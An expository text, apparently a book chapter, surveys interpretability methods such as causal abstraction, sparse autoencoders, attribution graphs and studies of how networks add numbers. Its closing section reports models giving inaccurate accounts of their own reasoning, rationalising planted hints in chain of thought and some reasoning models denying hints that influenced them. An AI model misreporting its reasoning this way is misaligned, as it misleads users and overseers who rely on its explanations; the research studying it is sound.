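Ablation and patching can locate important components, and causal abstraction can test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues began developing it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, matches each of its intermediate variables to some of the network's activations, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect on the output as making the matching change to its activations.

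Suppose a network predicts how far an object falls, given the strength of gravity *g* and the time *t*. It always gives the right answer, ½gt². One possible algorithm squares the time and multiplies by ½g. Another finds the object's final speed, gt, and multiplies half of it by the time. Both always give the same answer, so we can't distinguish them by asking the network about falling objects.

To distinguish them, the researcher needs two inputs, a base with g = 10 and t = 2, and a source with g = 4 and t = 3. The correct distances are 20 and 18 metres. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, which means running the network on the base but setting the activations that supposedly hold the intermediate variable to their values from the source.

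| Candidate algorithm | Variable taken from the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Square the time first | t² = 9 | ½ × 10 × 9 = 45 |
| Find the final speed first | gt = 12 | ½ × 12 × 2 = 12 |

An output of 45 would support the first row. If the network still answered 20, it probably doesn't use those activations, or it has another copy of the information. An answer of 18 would suggest that the activations contain the finished answer rather than an intermediate step.

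The strict definition requires the algorithm and the network to match for every input and every intervention. Real networks rarely match an algorithm this closely, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains how to measure an approximate match using interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that have the predicted result.

A variable may also be spread over many activations, each of which helps represent several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses distributed alignment search to find a direction, or a set of directions, to swap. The method learns these directions from examples of what the output should be after a swap. It can find a variable that no single neuron holds, but only if the researcher has already thought of that variable.

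### Sparse autoencoders

When researchers have no candidate algorithm, they need another way to divide the network into meaningful parts. Attention heads are large and may serve unrelated functions in different texts. Neurons are smaller but often respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at a time.

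A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe its basic form. It approximates an activation vector x by a sum

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

plus a constant vector. Each d is a learned direction, and each z is a number that records how strongly the corresponding feature is active. None of the z values is negative, and most are zero. Training reduces

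‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and the second penalises activity. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the vector (3, 4) perfectly from the first two, with strengths of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a strength of 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. Real autoencoders are far larger. Those that Korznikov and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, have 73,728 directions for vectors of 2,304 numbers.

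Researchers or a language model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way. But a list of features does not show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a transcoder is better suited to showing this. It learns to imitate what a part of the network does to the activations, rather than to rebuild them at one point, so its features take part in the computation.

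### From Dallas to Austin

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to one another and to a particular output. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Train a transcoder to imitate the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. Its features can contribute to several later layers.
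2. Run the original model on a prompt and keep its attention weights fixed. Wherever the imitation differs from the original, add a correction, called an error node.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Remove the parts with little influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.
5. Group related features by hand and label the groups.

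In the third step, a feature's contribution to another feature is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. The total input to "say Austin" is the sum of all such contributions.

In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024. They asked it to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

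The graph contained evidence of both. In one path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin existed alongside it. The graph describes the imitation, though, so the researchers tested the two-step path by changing the features' activity in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
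| Suppress the "Dallas" features | "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | "Say a capital" features weaken, but "Texas" features hardly change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a prompt about Oakland. Replacing the Texas features with them is much like an interchange intervention, with the state as the intermediate variable. If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the replacement should not have changed its answer to Sacramento. The result is good evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step, but it does not show how much the memorised link contributes when the features are left unchanged.

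Agreement between the graph and the model's internal features is sometimes less informative than it looks. Lindsey and colleagues' method holds the activations in some layers at their altered values, which guarantees the predicted direct effects on features in those layers. They therefore regard changes in the model's answers as the most important test.

The researchers also gave the model a medical case, which *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses as evidence of understanding. A woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and, according to the graph, reached this choice through features for a diagnosis that would explain the woman's symptoms. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead asked about decreased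 appetite, which fitted its alternative diagnosis.

### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues report that, by their own judgement, their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are among these successes, and even there the graphs show only a small fraction of what the model does.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the relevant parts of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most probable next token matched the original in 50% of cases. They excluded tokens that the model predicted very confidently, which would have been easier to match. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and failed to reconstruct about 22% of the activity, by a standard measure of error. The error nodes fill this gap for each prompt, but nobody knows what they represent.

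The imitation could match the activations perfectly and still use a different mechanism. To check this, the researchers removed individual features and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the order matched exactly. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse over many layers.

The graphs also leave out what determines where the model attends, because the method keeps the attention weights fixed. For the text about Aunt Sally, the graph shows that an earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer "Sally". It does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, which is the step that defines an induction head. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945, and the graph traces the answer to a feature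 that was active on the correct option. It does not show how the model identified that option as correct.

Features may also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", but no single "say 'during'" feature was active for all of them. This is one reason they group features by hand, which takes time and depends on the researcher's judgement. *ADAG* (2026) presents a method that groups and describes features automatically. It also notes that researchers have found very similar two-step circuits for state capitals in another closed-source model and in Llama 3.1 8B, so the Dallas result is unlikely to be specific to Haiku.

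Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made circuit tracing available for popular open-weight models. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports results that largely support the method. The results also tentatively suggest that different kinds of transcoder may divide up the same mechanism differently.

### Networks with a known answer

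It is hard to tell whether such tools work if nobody knows the right explanation. One solution is to build networks whose algorithm is known. The program Tracr compiles a short piece of code into the parameters of a transformer, so a researcher can check whether a tool recovers the code. But compiled networks may be unlike trained ones, so a tool that works on them might fail on ordinary models.

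*InterpBench* (2024) addresses this by training networks to follow the compiled algorithms. It uses a version of interchange intervention training, a technique from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) that rewards a network when swapping its activations has the same effect as the matching swap in the algorithm. The benchmark contains 85 such networks, plus one that follows a simplified version of a circuit proposed for GPT-2, an early language model. That circuit is meant to explain how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Training makes these networks more realistic, but their structure is still unusually tidy because people designed it.

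Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, take a different approach. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares tools on five language models and four tasks, in two tracks:

- **Circuit localisation** asks a tool to find the components and connections that matter most for a task. The score depends on how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the full model's behaviour.
- **Causal variable localisation** asks a tool to find where the model represents a given variable. The score depends on whether changing that representation changes the output as expected.

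The best tools for finding circuits were attribution methods, which estimate the effects of many patches without running each one, and methods that learn which connections to switch off. Distributed alignment search was the best tool for finding variables, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

This is a disappointing result for sparse autoencoders, but the comparison is not quite even. Distributed alignment search is trained on examples that indicate which variable to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder divides up the activations without that information. The result is a good reason to prefer distributed alignment search when a researcher has a specific hypothesis. It is weaker evidence about which method is better for discovering variables that nobody has proposed.

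*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants improved the scores. In one track, combining several circuit-finding methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped. In the other, methods with nonlinear steps did substantially better. As with nonlinear probes, though, a higher score may partly reflect computation done by the method itself rather than by the model being studied.

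### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

As with probes, a simple control for these tools is to apply them to an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare trained Pythia language models with versions whose parameters were random, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which words would activate that feature.

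The predictions were often about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, accuracy fell nearly to chance. A random network normally starts from the same vector each time a word appears, so a feature can respond to that word and receive a sensible description even though the network has learned nothing about it.

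Unlike the average interpretability score, the variety of words that features responded to distinguished trained networks from random ones. This variety increased in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if the features there represented more abstract concepts, while features in the later layers of random networks still responded mostly to one word or a few. A high average interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the features.

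Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When every feature was equally common, three of the types accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features (only 3 in one case). The fourth type, which allows a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, the fourth type recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. All four found mainly the common features.

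The researchers also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts random, or close to random. The scores were nearly the same:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the several "partly random" designs leaves considerable room for learning. It lets each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point falls to 0.8. The direction can then have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to the starting point. The similar scores show that the tests can't confirm that the autoencoder found the network's own features, but good scores for this design don't prove that it learned nothing.

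These results concern sparse autoencoders, not the transcoders behind the Dallas graph, though similar problems could affect both. The Dallas result has better support than an interpretability score because the researchers predicted how the model's answer would change and then changed it. But the editing scores in the table show that partly random directions can also be useful for changing an output. The strongest evidence in the Dallas case is therefore that several different changes had the specific effects the two-step explanation predicted.

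### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a tool that works perfectly might not identify a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation and test them all. They found that:

- several circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour;
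- a single circuit could have several interpretations;
- several algorithms could pass the tests of causal abstraction for the same network;
- a single algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

A network that computes whether exactly one of two statements is true could use different algorithms. One checks that at least one statement is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both algorithms always give the same answer, so only interventions on intermediate steps could distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues found that such interventions may not be enough, because a researcher who is free to choose which activations to match with each variable may find a match for more than one algorithm.

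In the example of falling objects, one set of activations might pass the test for t² and another might pass the test for gt. Either result, reported alone, would look as if it had revealed the network's algorithm. Researchers therefore need to test rival algorithms in the same way, and with as much effort, as the one they favour.

One could reply that the standards were too weak. Méloux and colleagues themselves refer to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, and each added criterion could eliminate some candidates. For example, a researcher could require the same match to hold for new inputs and for several variables at once.

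Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Someone who wants to know whether a model identifies the state before naming its capital does not need a complete list of the components involved. If every circuit that passes the tests includes that step, the answer is the same whichever circuit is correct. This reply fails when the candidate explanations differ on the question being asked, as the two algorithms for falling distances do.

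Some of the variety may also be real, because a model may handle different examples of a task in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) questions the usual practice of looking for one circuit per task. It found that circuits for different versions of the same task had few connections in common and often worked poorly on the other versions. Its method therefore groups examples that the model seems to process alike before looking for a circuit, and treats the groups as hypotheses to test. The results fit the idea that a language model contains a varied mix of mechanisms, but they do not explain why Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for one fixed behaviour.

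It is uncertain how far this finding extends to large language models, since nobody could list every possible explanation of a model with billions of parameters. A larger network has more activations to choose from, which could make accidental matches easier to find. But it also performs many tasks with the same components, which could rule out explanations that fit only one task. In either case, a researcher who finds an unfamiliar algorithm in a network can't yet conclude that the network's strategy is non-human, because the method a person would use might pass the same tests.

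## A worked case: how neural networks add numbers

Addition is convenient for tracing behaviour to an algorithm, because the right answers are known and most people learned the same method at school: add the ones, carry if necessary, then add the tens. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues give one of the most complete explanations of how a network adds. They trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

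The network had only one layer. It received each number as an arbitrary token, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. A person would probably add the numbers to get 150, then subtract 113, but the network learned to turn the numbers into angles.

### Adding angles

A clock face works modulo 12, so seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock. The hours are 30 degrees apart, which puts 9 at 270 degrees and 7 at 210. Adding these angles gives 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, the position of 4.

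The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which give a position on a circle. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, it adds *a* and *b* in three steps:

1. It converts the two numbers to cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

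3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. For 9 and 7 on the clock, the second step gives a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the position of 4. In the third step, 4 scores 1, its neighbour 5 scores 0.87, and 10, directly opposite, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, and the number next to the right answer would score 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using several circles at once, with angles of

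wₖ = 2πk/113

for different whole numbers *k*. When *k* is 14, neighbours are 45 degrees apart and easy to distinguish. But numbers eight apart now lie almost in the same place, because 8 × 14 is 112, nearly a full turn of 113 steps. When *k* is 35, numbers eight apart are on nearly opposite sides. The network in the main experiment used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, its neighbour about −2, and the number eight places away about 1.4.

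Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with a method one might have expected a network to learn, which is to represent numbers as lengths along a line and add the lengths, as on a slide rule.

### How the researchers checked the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence:

- The vectors for the 113 numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. Attention weights and activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased.
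- The activations contained the combinations that the formulas require. For *k* = 14, for example, one combination was 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), where the formula requires the two coefficients to be equal.
- Of the 512 neurons (the individual units in the part of the layer that processes each vector separately), 433 responded mainly to a single frequency.
- A sum of just five cosines, one for each circle, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores for all possible answers to all possible problems.

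The ablations provide the strongest support. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's predictions substantially worse, and removing all five reduced them to chance. When the researchers removed everything except these frequencies, the predictions improved, with the loss falling by 70%. If the network had also relied on some other method, removing it should have made the predictions worse.

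The analysis also explained why the network was slow to generalise. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on new pairs, and its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the angle method had begun to form after about 1,400 passes. For thousands of passes, the network shifted from memorised answers to this general method while its score on the training pairs stayed perfect. The sudden improvement on new pairs came later, as a penalty on large parameters removed what remained of the memorised answers.

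Other researchers have found similar methods. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicates the result for 113 numbers and treats modular addition as one case of a broader class of mathematical operations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained on pictures of numbers also combines waves using trigonometric identities. These results don't establish that all neural networks do modular addition this way.

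### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that this conclusion would be wrong. They trained two one-layer networks to add modulo 59. One, a standard transformer, used the method above, which they call the Clock algorithm. The other had constant attention weights, so it could not use attention to multiply numbers, as the second step of the Clock requires. This network also arranged the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two inputs' positions.

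On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints for pairs that add up to 4 look like this:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 60° and 60° | 60° | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 30° and 90° | 60° | 0.87 |
| 9 and 7 | 270° and 210° | 240° | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | 0° and 120° | 60° | 0.5 |
| 11 and 5 | 330° and 150° | None | 0 |

Since 60 and 240 degrees are opposite directions, all these points lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the points nearest that line form two opposite slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm. The network finds the answer by identifying which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

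The last row shows the weakness of the method. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is the centre of the circle, but so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, which add up to 2, so the network cannot compute both sums from this circle alone. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors, and the network needs several circles to compensate. When the researchers left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of problems right, and with three it got 91.4%.

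The two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza's scores depend on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the right answer varied among pairs with the same difference, as a fraction of its overall variation. A low fraction means the score depends strongly on the difference. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one. They also compared how the scores responded to small changes in each input's vector. Taking a midpoint treats both inputs alike, so the responses should be similar. Their average similarity was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the standard one.

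These tests were necessary because the two formulas can fit much of the same data. On single circles from the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores, but the Clock formula accounted for 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same problem with artificial data, where each formula accounts for 81% of the variation in data generated with the other. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula could therefore mistake a Pizza network for a noisy Clock network.

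A finding about one trained system does not automatically hold for the general design it belongs to, which Chen and colleagues call the base system. Zhong and colleagues found that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others did not arrange the numbers on circles at all. Researchers need to vary the design and run tests that could detect other algorithms before claiming that a whole class of networks uses one algorithm. A less specific claim may hold more widely. For example, Clock and Pizza networks both represent numbers as angles, so a researcher could correctly claim that a network does this without knowing which of the two algorithms it uses.

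### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three of them on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

The researchers found that a number's activations contained waves that repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, as well as a part that grew steadily with the number. They describe this pattern as

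helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with a cosine and a sine for each period *T*, and a table of weights *C* that converts the list into activations. With only one period, this is the shape of a coiled spring, which goes round as it moves forward.

For 36 + 59, the angles would combine as follows:

| | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 129.6° |
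| 59 | 180° | 288° | 324° | 212.4° |
| Sum, less any full turns | 180° | 0° | 180° | 342° |
| Meaning | Odd | Ends in 0 or 5 | Ends in 5 | About 95 |

The last circle would be enough by itself if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. The faster circles help the model identify the right number.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for the first number in a sum with those from another sum. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit for the other sum's answer by 8.34. When they instead patched in only the fitted helix, which has nine terms, the logit rose by 7.21, 86% as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

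The researchers also traced the stages of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads carry the two numbers to the final token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn the helix into an answer. 1% of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the helix, the model kept about 75% of the accuracy it had with the real values.

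Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that this step uses the trigonometric identities. This gap matters because the Pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on circles and ends with the cosine and sine of their sum. The experiments are good evidence of how the models represent the inputs and the result, but not of how they compute the result from the inputs.

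The helix was also less successful on some other tasks. When the models had to multiply a number by 1.5 or divide it by 5, nine directions chosen simply to summarise the activations worked better. The models' representations of numbers probably have structure that the helix leaves out.

### Many local rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) seem to give a contrary account. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They first used activation patching to find the circuit for arithmetic. When they applied mean ablation to everything else in Llama 3 8B, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, on a measure based on the logit for the right answer.

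They then examined the most important neurons and found that many followed simple rules, which the paper calls heuristics. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits for numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron would leave 31 candidates. A rule for results that end in 8 would narrow them down to 158, 168 and 178, and another rule could favour the lowest of these. Each rule raises the right answer's logit only slightly, but together they can raise it above the others.

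An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. This figure is somewhat generous, because a neuron counted as a match if it overlapped with a rule by more than 60%, and the researchers had chosen the types by looking at such neurons. The 96% shows that the researchers had found the right components, but it doesn't measure whether those components follow the rules.

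The ablations test the rules more directly. The model solved about 95% of the selected problems before the ablations. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and had less effect on other problems. The partial drop makes sense if several rules contribute to each answer.

The researchers also looked for gaps in the rules that might explain the model's mistakes. They found that problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than those it got right, but that these neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. In Pythia, the rules developed gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method, whereas the small network switched from memorised answers to angles.

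*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that such neurons in Llama 3 models largely keep their roles whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code, though less consistently for division. The rules therefore seem to depend on the numbers rather than how they are written.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs, the same method as for the capital of Texas, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two main paths that run in parallel:

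- One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines features for "about 36" and "about 60" into a feature for a sum of about 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5".

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Children learn to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 to the tens column, but this method does not need that step because the estimate already determines the tens digit.

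Like most people, Haiku has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Someone checking a bill might also estimate the total and look at the last digits, as Haiku does. Haiku's method differs from the one taught in school mainly in how the steps fit together.

The researchers tested the paths by reversing the activity of particular features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had combined the estimate with the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they reversed "ends in 9", it answered 91, although the same pattern would give the last digit of 6 + 6, which is 2. The experiments are therefore better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of how the last digit changes.

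The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that did not look like arithmetic. In one, Haiku predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995, so the last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence of a general procedure than another correct sum would be, because the model had to detect that the text required addition.

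When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer to 36 + 59, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. They made another attribution graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before. Haiku had therefore described a correct way to add the numbers, but not the one it had used. The researchers point out that a model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. It can learn the explanation by imitating people who describe the school method, whatever calculation it performs itself.

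### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from looking at different parts of the calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the representation of each number, Nikankin and colleagues with individual neurons, and the Anthropic researchers with the features behind one answer. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a local rule, but its activity repeats every ten numbers, so it can also be part of a circle with a period of 10. A neuron that responds to a range of results could similarly reflect the slower circle and the steadily growing part of the helix. Haiku's two paths correspond roughly to these fast and slow parts.

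The Anthropic researchers also consider their results compatible with both other accounts. They found features that behave like the rules, and others that resemble the neurons in GPT-J. But some features do not fit the helix well, such as one for numbers that begin with 95 (95 itself or 950 to 959).

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to connecting the accounts. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that it uses for other sums. Its activations also represent the months in a circle, but this would have been a misleading clue to the algorithm because it suggests that the model adds modulo 12, as on a clock.

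Feucht and colleagues traced this addition to 28 neurons in one layer, which the model uses for all the tasks they studied. The neurons form separate groups, each of which computes the sum for one period. This suggests how both accounts can be true. A single neuron may look like a local rule, while its group adds angles on one circle. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* similarly describes this mechanism as several parallel computations that are each ambiguous but together determine the answer.

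The result concerns only one model, and 28 neurons are few compared with the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues found important for each operation in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Many of the others may prepare the inputs or turn the sum into an answer, but some may follow rules that have nothing to do with circles. Researchers also still disagree about whether the parts form one algorithm. If they do, changing the angle of one input on the circle with period 10 should change the last digit correctly for almost every pair of numbers. If the model instead has a collection of separate rules, the same change might work for some pairs and fail for others.

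All three accounts of language models describe small sums that the model answers immediately. A model that writes out its working could follow the school method in the text, whatever method it uses within each step. The method also depends on how a model reads numbers. GPT-J, Pythia and the Llama models treat a number such as 36 as one token, but Gemma 2 9B reads each digit separately, so it also needs a way to combine them.

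## What a system's account of its own reasoning can show

Unlike an animal or an infant, a language model can be asked how it solved a task, and it will usually give a fluent and plausible account. The account is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer, but fluency is poor evidence of faithfulness. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, although it had computed the sum differently.

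Haiku could have learned that account by imitating people's explanations. Imitation may give a correct description when a model uses a human method, but it will make the description sound human even when the method is unlike ours. Self-reports are therefore least reliable when a model uses the non-human strategies a researcher is looking for.

### Three kinds of report

An explanation that a model gives after answering is faithful only if it describes the steps that led to the answer, not just a method that would have led to it. The rules that models stated for ConceptARC puzzles may describe only such a method.

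A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. It can be unfaithful because the answer does not depend on the written steps, or because the text leaves out something that influenced the answer.

The third kind is a report on an internal state, such as a claim to be thinking about bread. Such a report is faithful only if the state exists and the report depends on it. A model may correctly call itself a neural network because it learned to say so, without examining anything inside itself.

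Researchers can rarely observe the whole process behind an answer, so they usually detect unfaithful reasoning through inconsistent behaviour, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains.

### Planted hints

One way to produce such an inconsistency is to plant a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The tester asks the question again and adds that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably influenced it, and a complete chain of thought should mention the professor. The usual measure is

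acknowledgement rate = changed answers that mention the hint / all changed answers

If 40 of 100 answers change to the hinted option and 10 of those mention the hint, the rate is 25%. Some answers would have changed without the hint because of random variation between runs. If repeating the questions without a hint changes four answers to the same options, the hint caused about 36 of the changes, and the rate is closer to 28%.

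Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write a chain of thought that rationalised it, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. Later tests extended this finding to models trained to reason. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some of these models explicitly denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably influenced their answers.

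How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logical puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Its average would be about 48% if half the hints were helpful, and about 11% if nine in ten were. Averages from different tests are therefore comparable only if the tests used similar hints. The figure for helpful hints may also be low partly because some of them pointed to an answer the model would have reached anyway.

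*Lie to Me* also cites a comparison in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Reasoning models produce two texts, the reasoning and the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that faithfulness differs between the two in open-weight models, so testers need to say which one they checked.

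The rest of a chain of thought may be true even if it never mentions the hint, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a chain of thought can still be faithful. For example, the professor's opinion might prompt a model to examine option C first, and the model might then find a sound argument for it. The written argument would leave out the opinion's influence, but it could still be what determined the answer.

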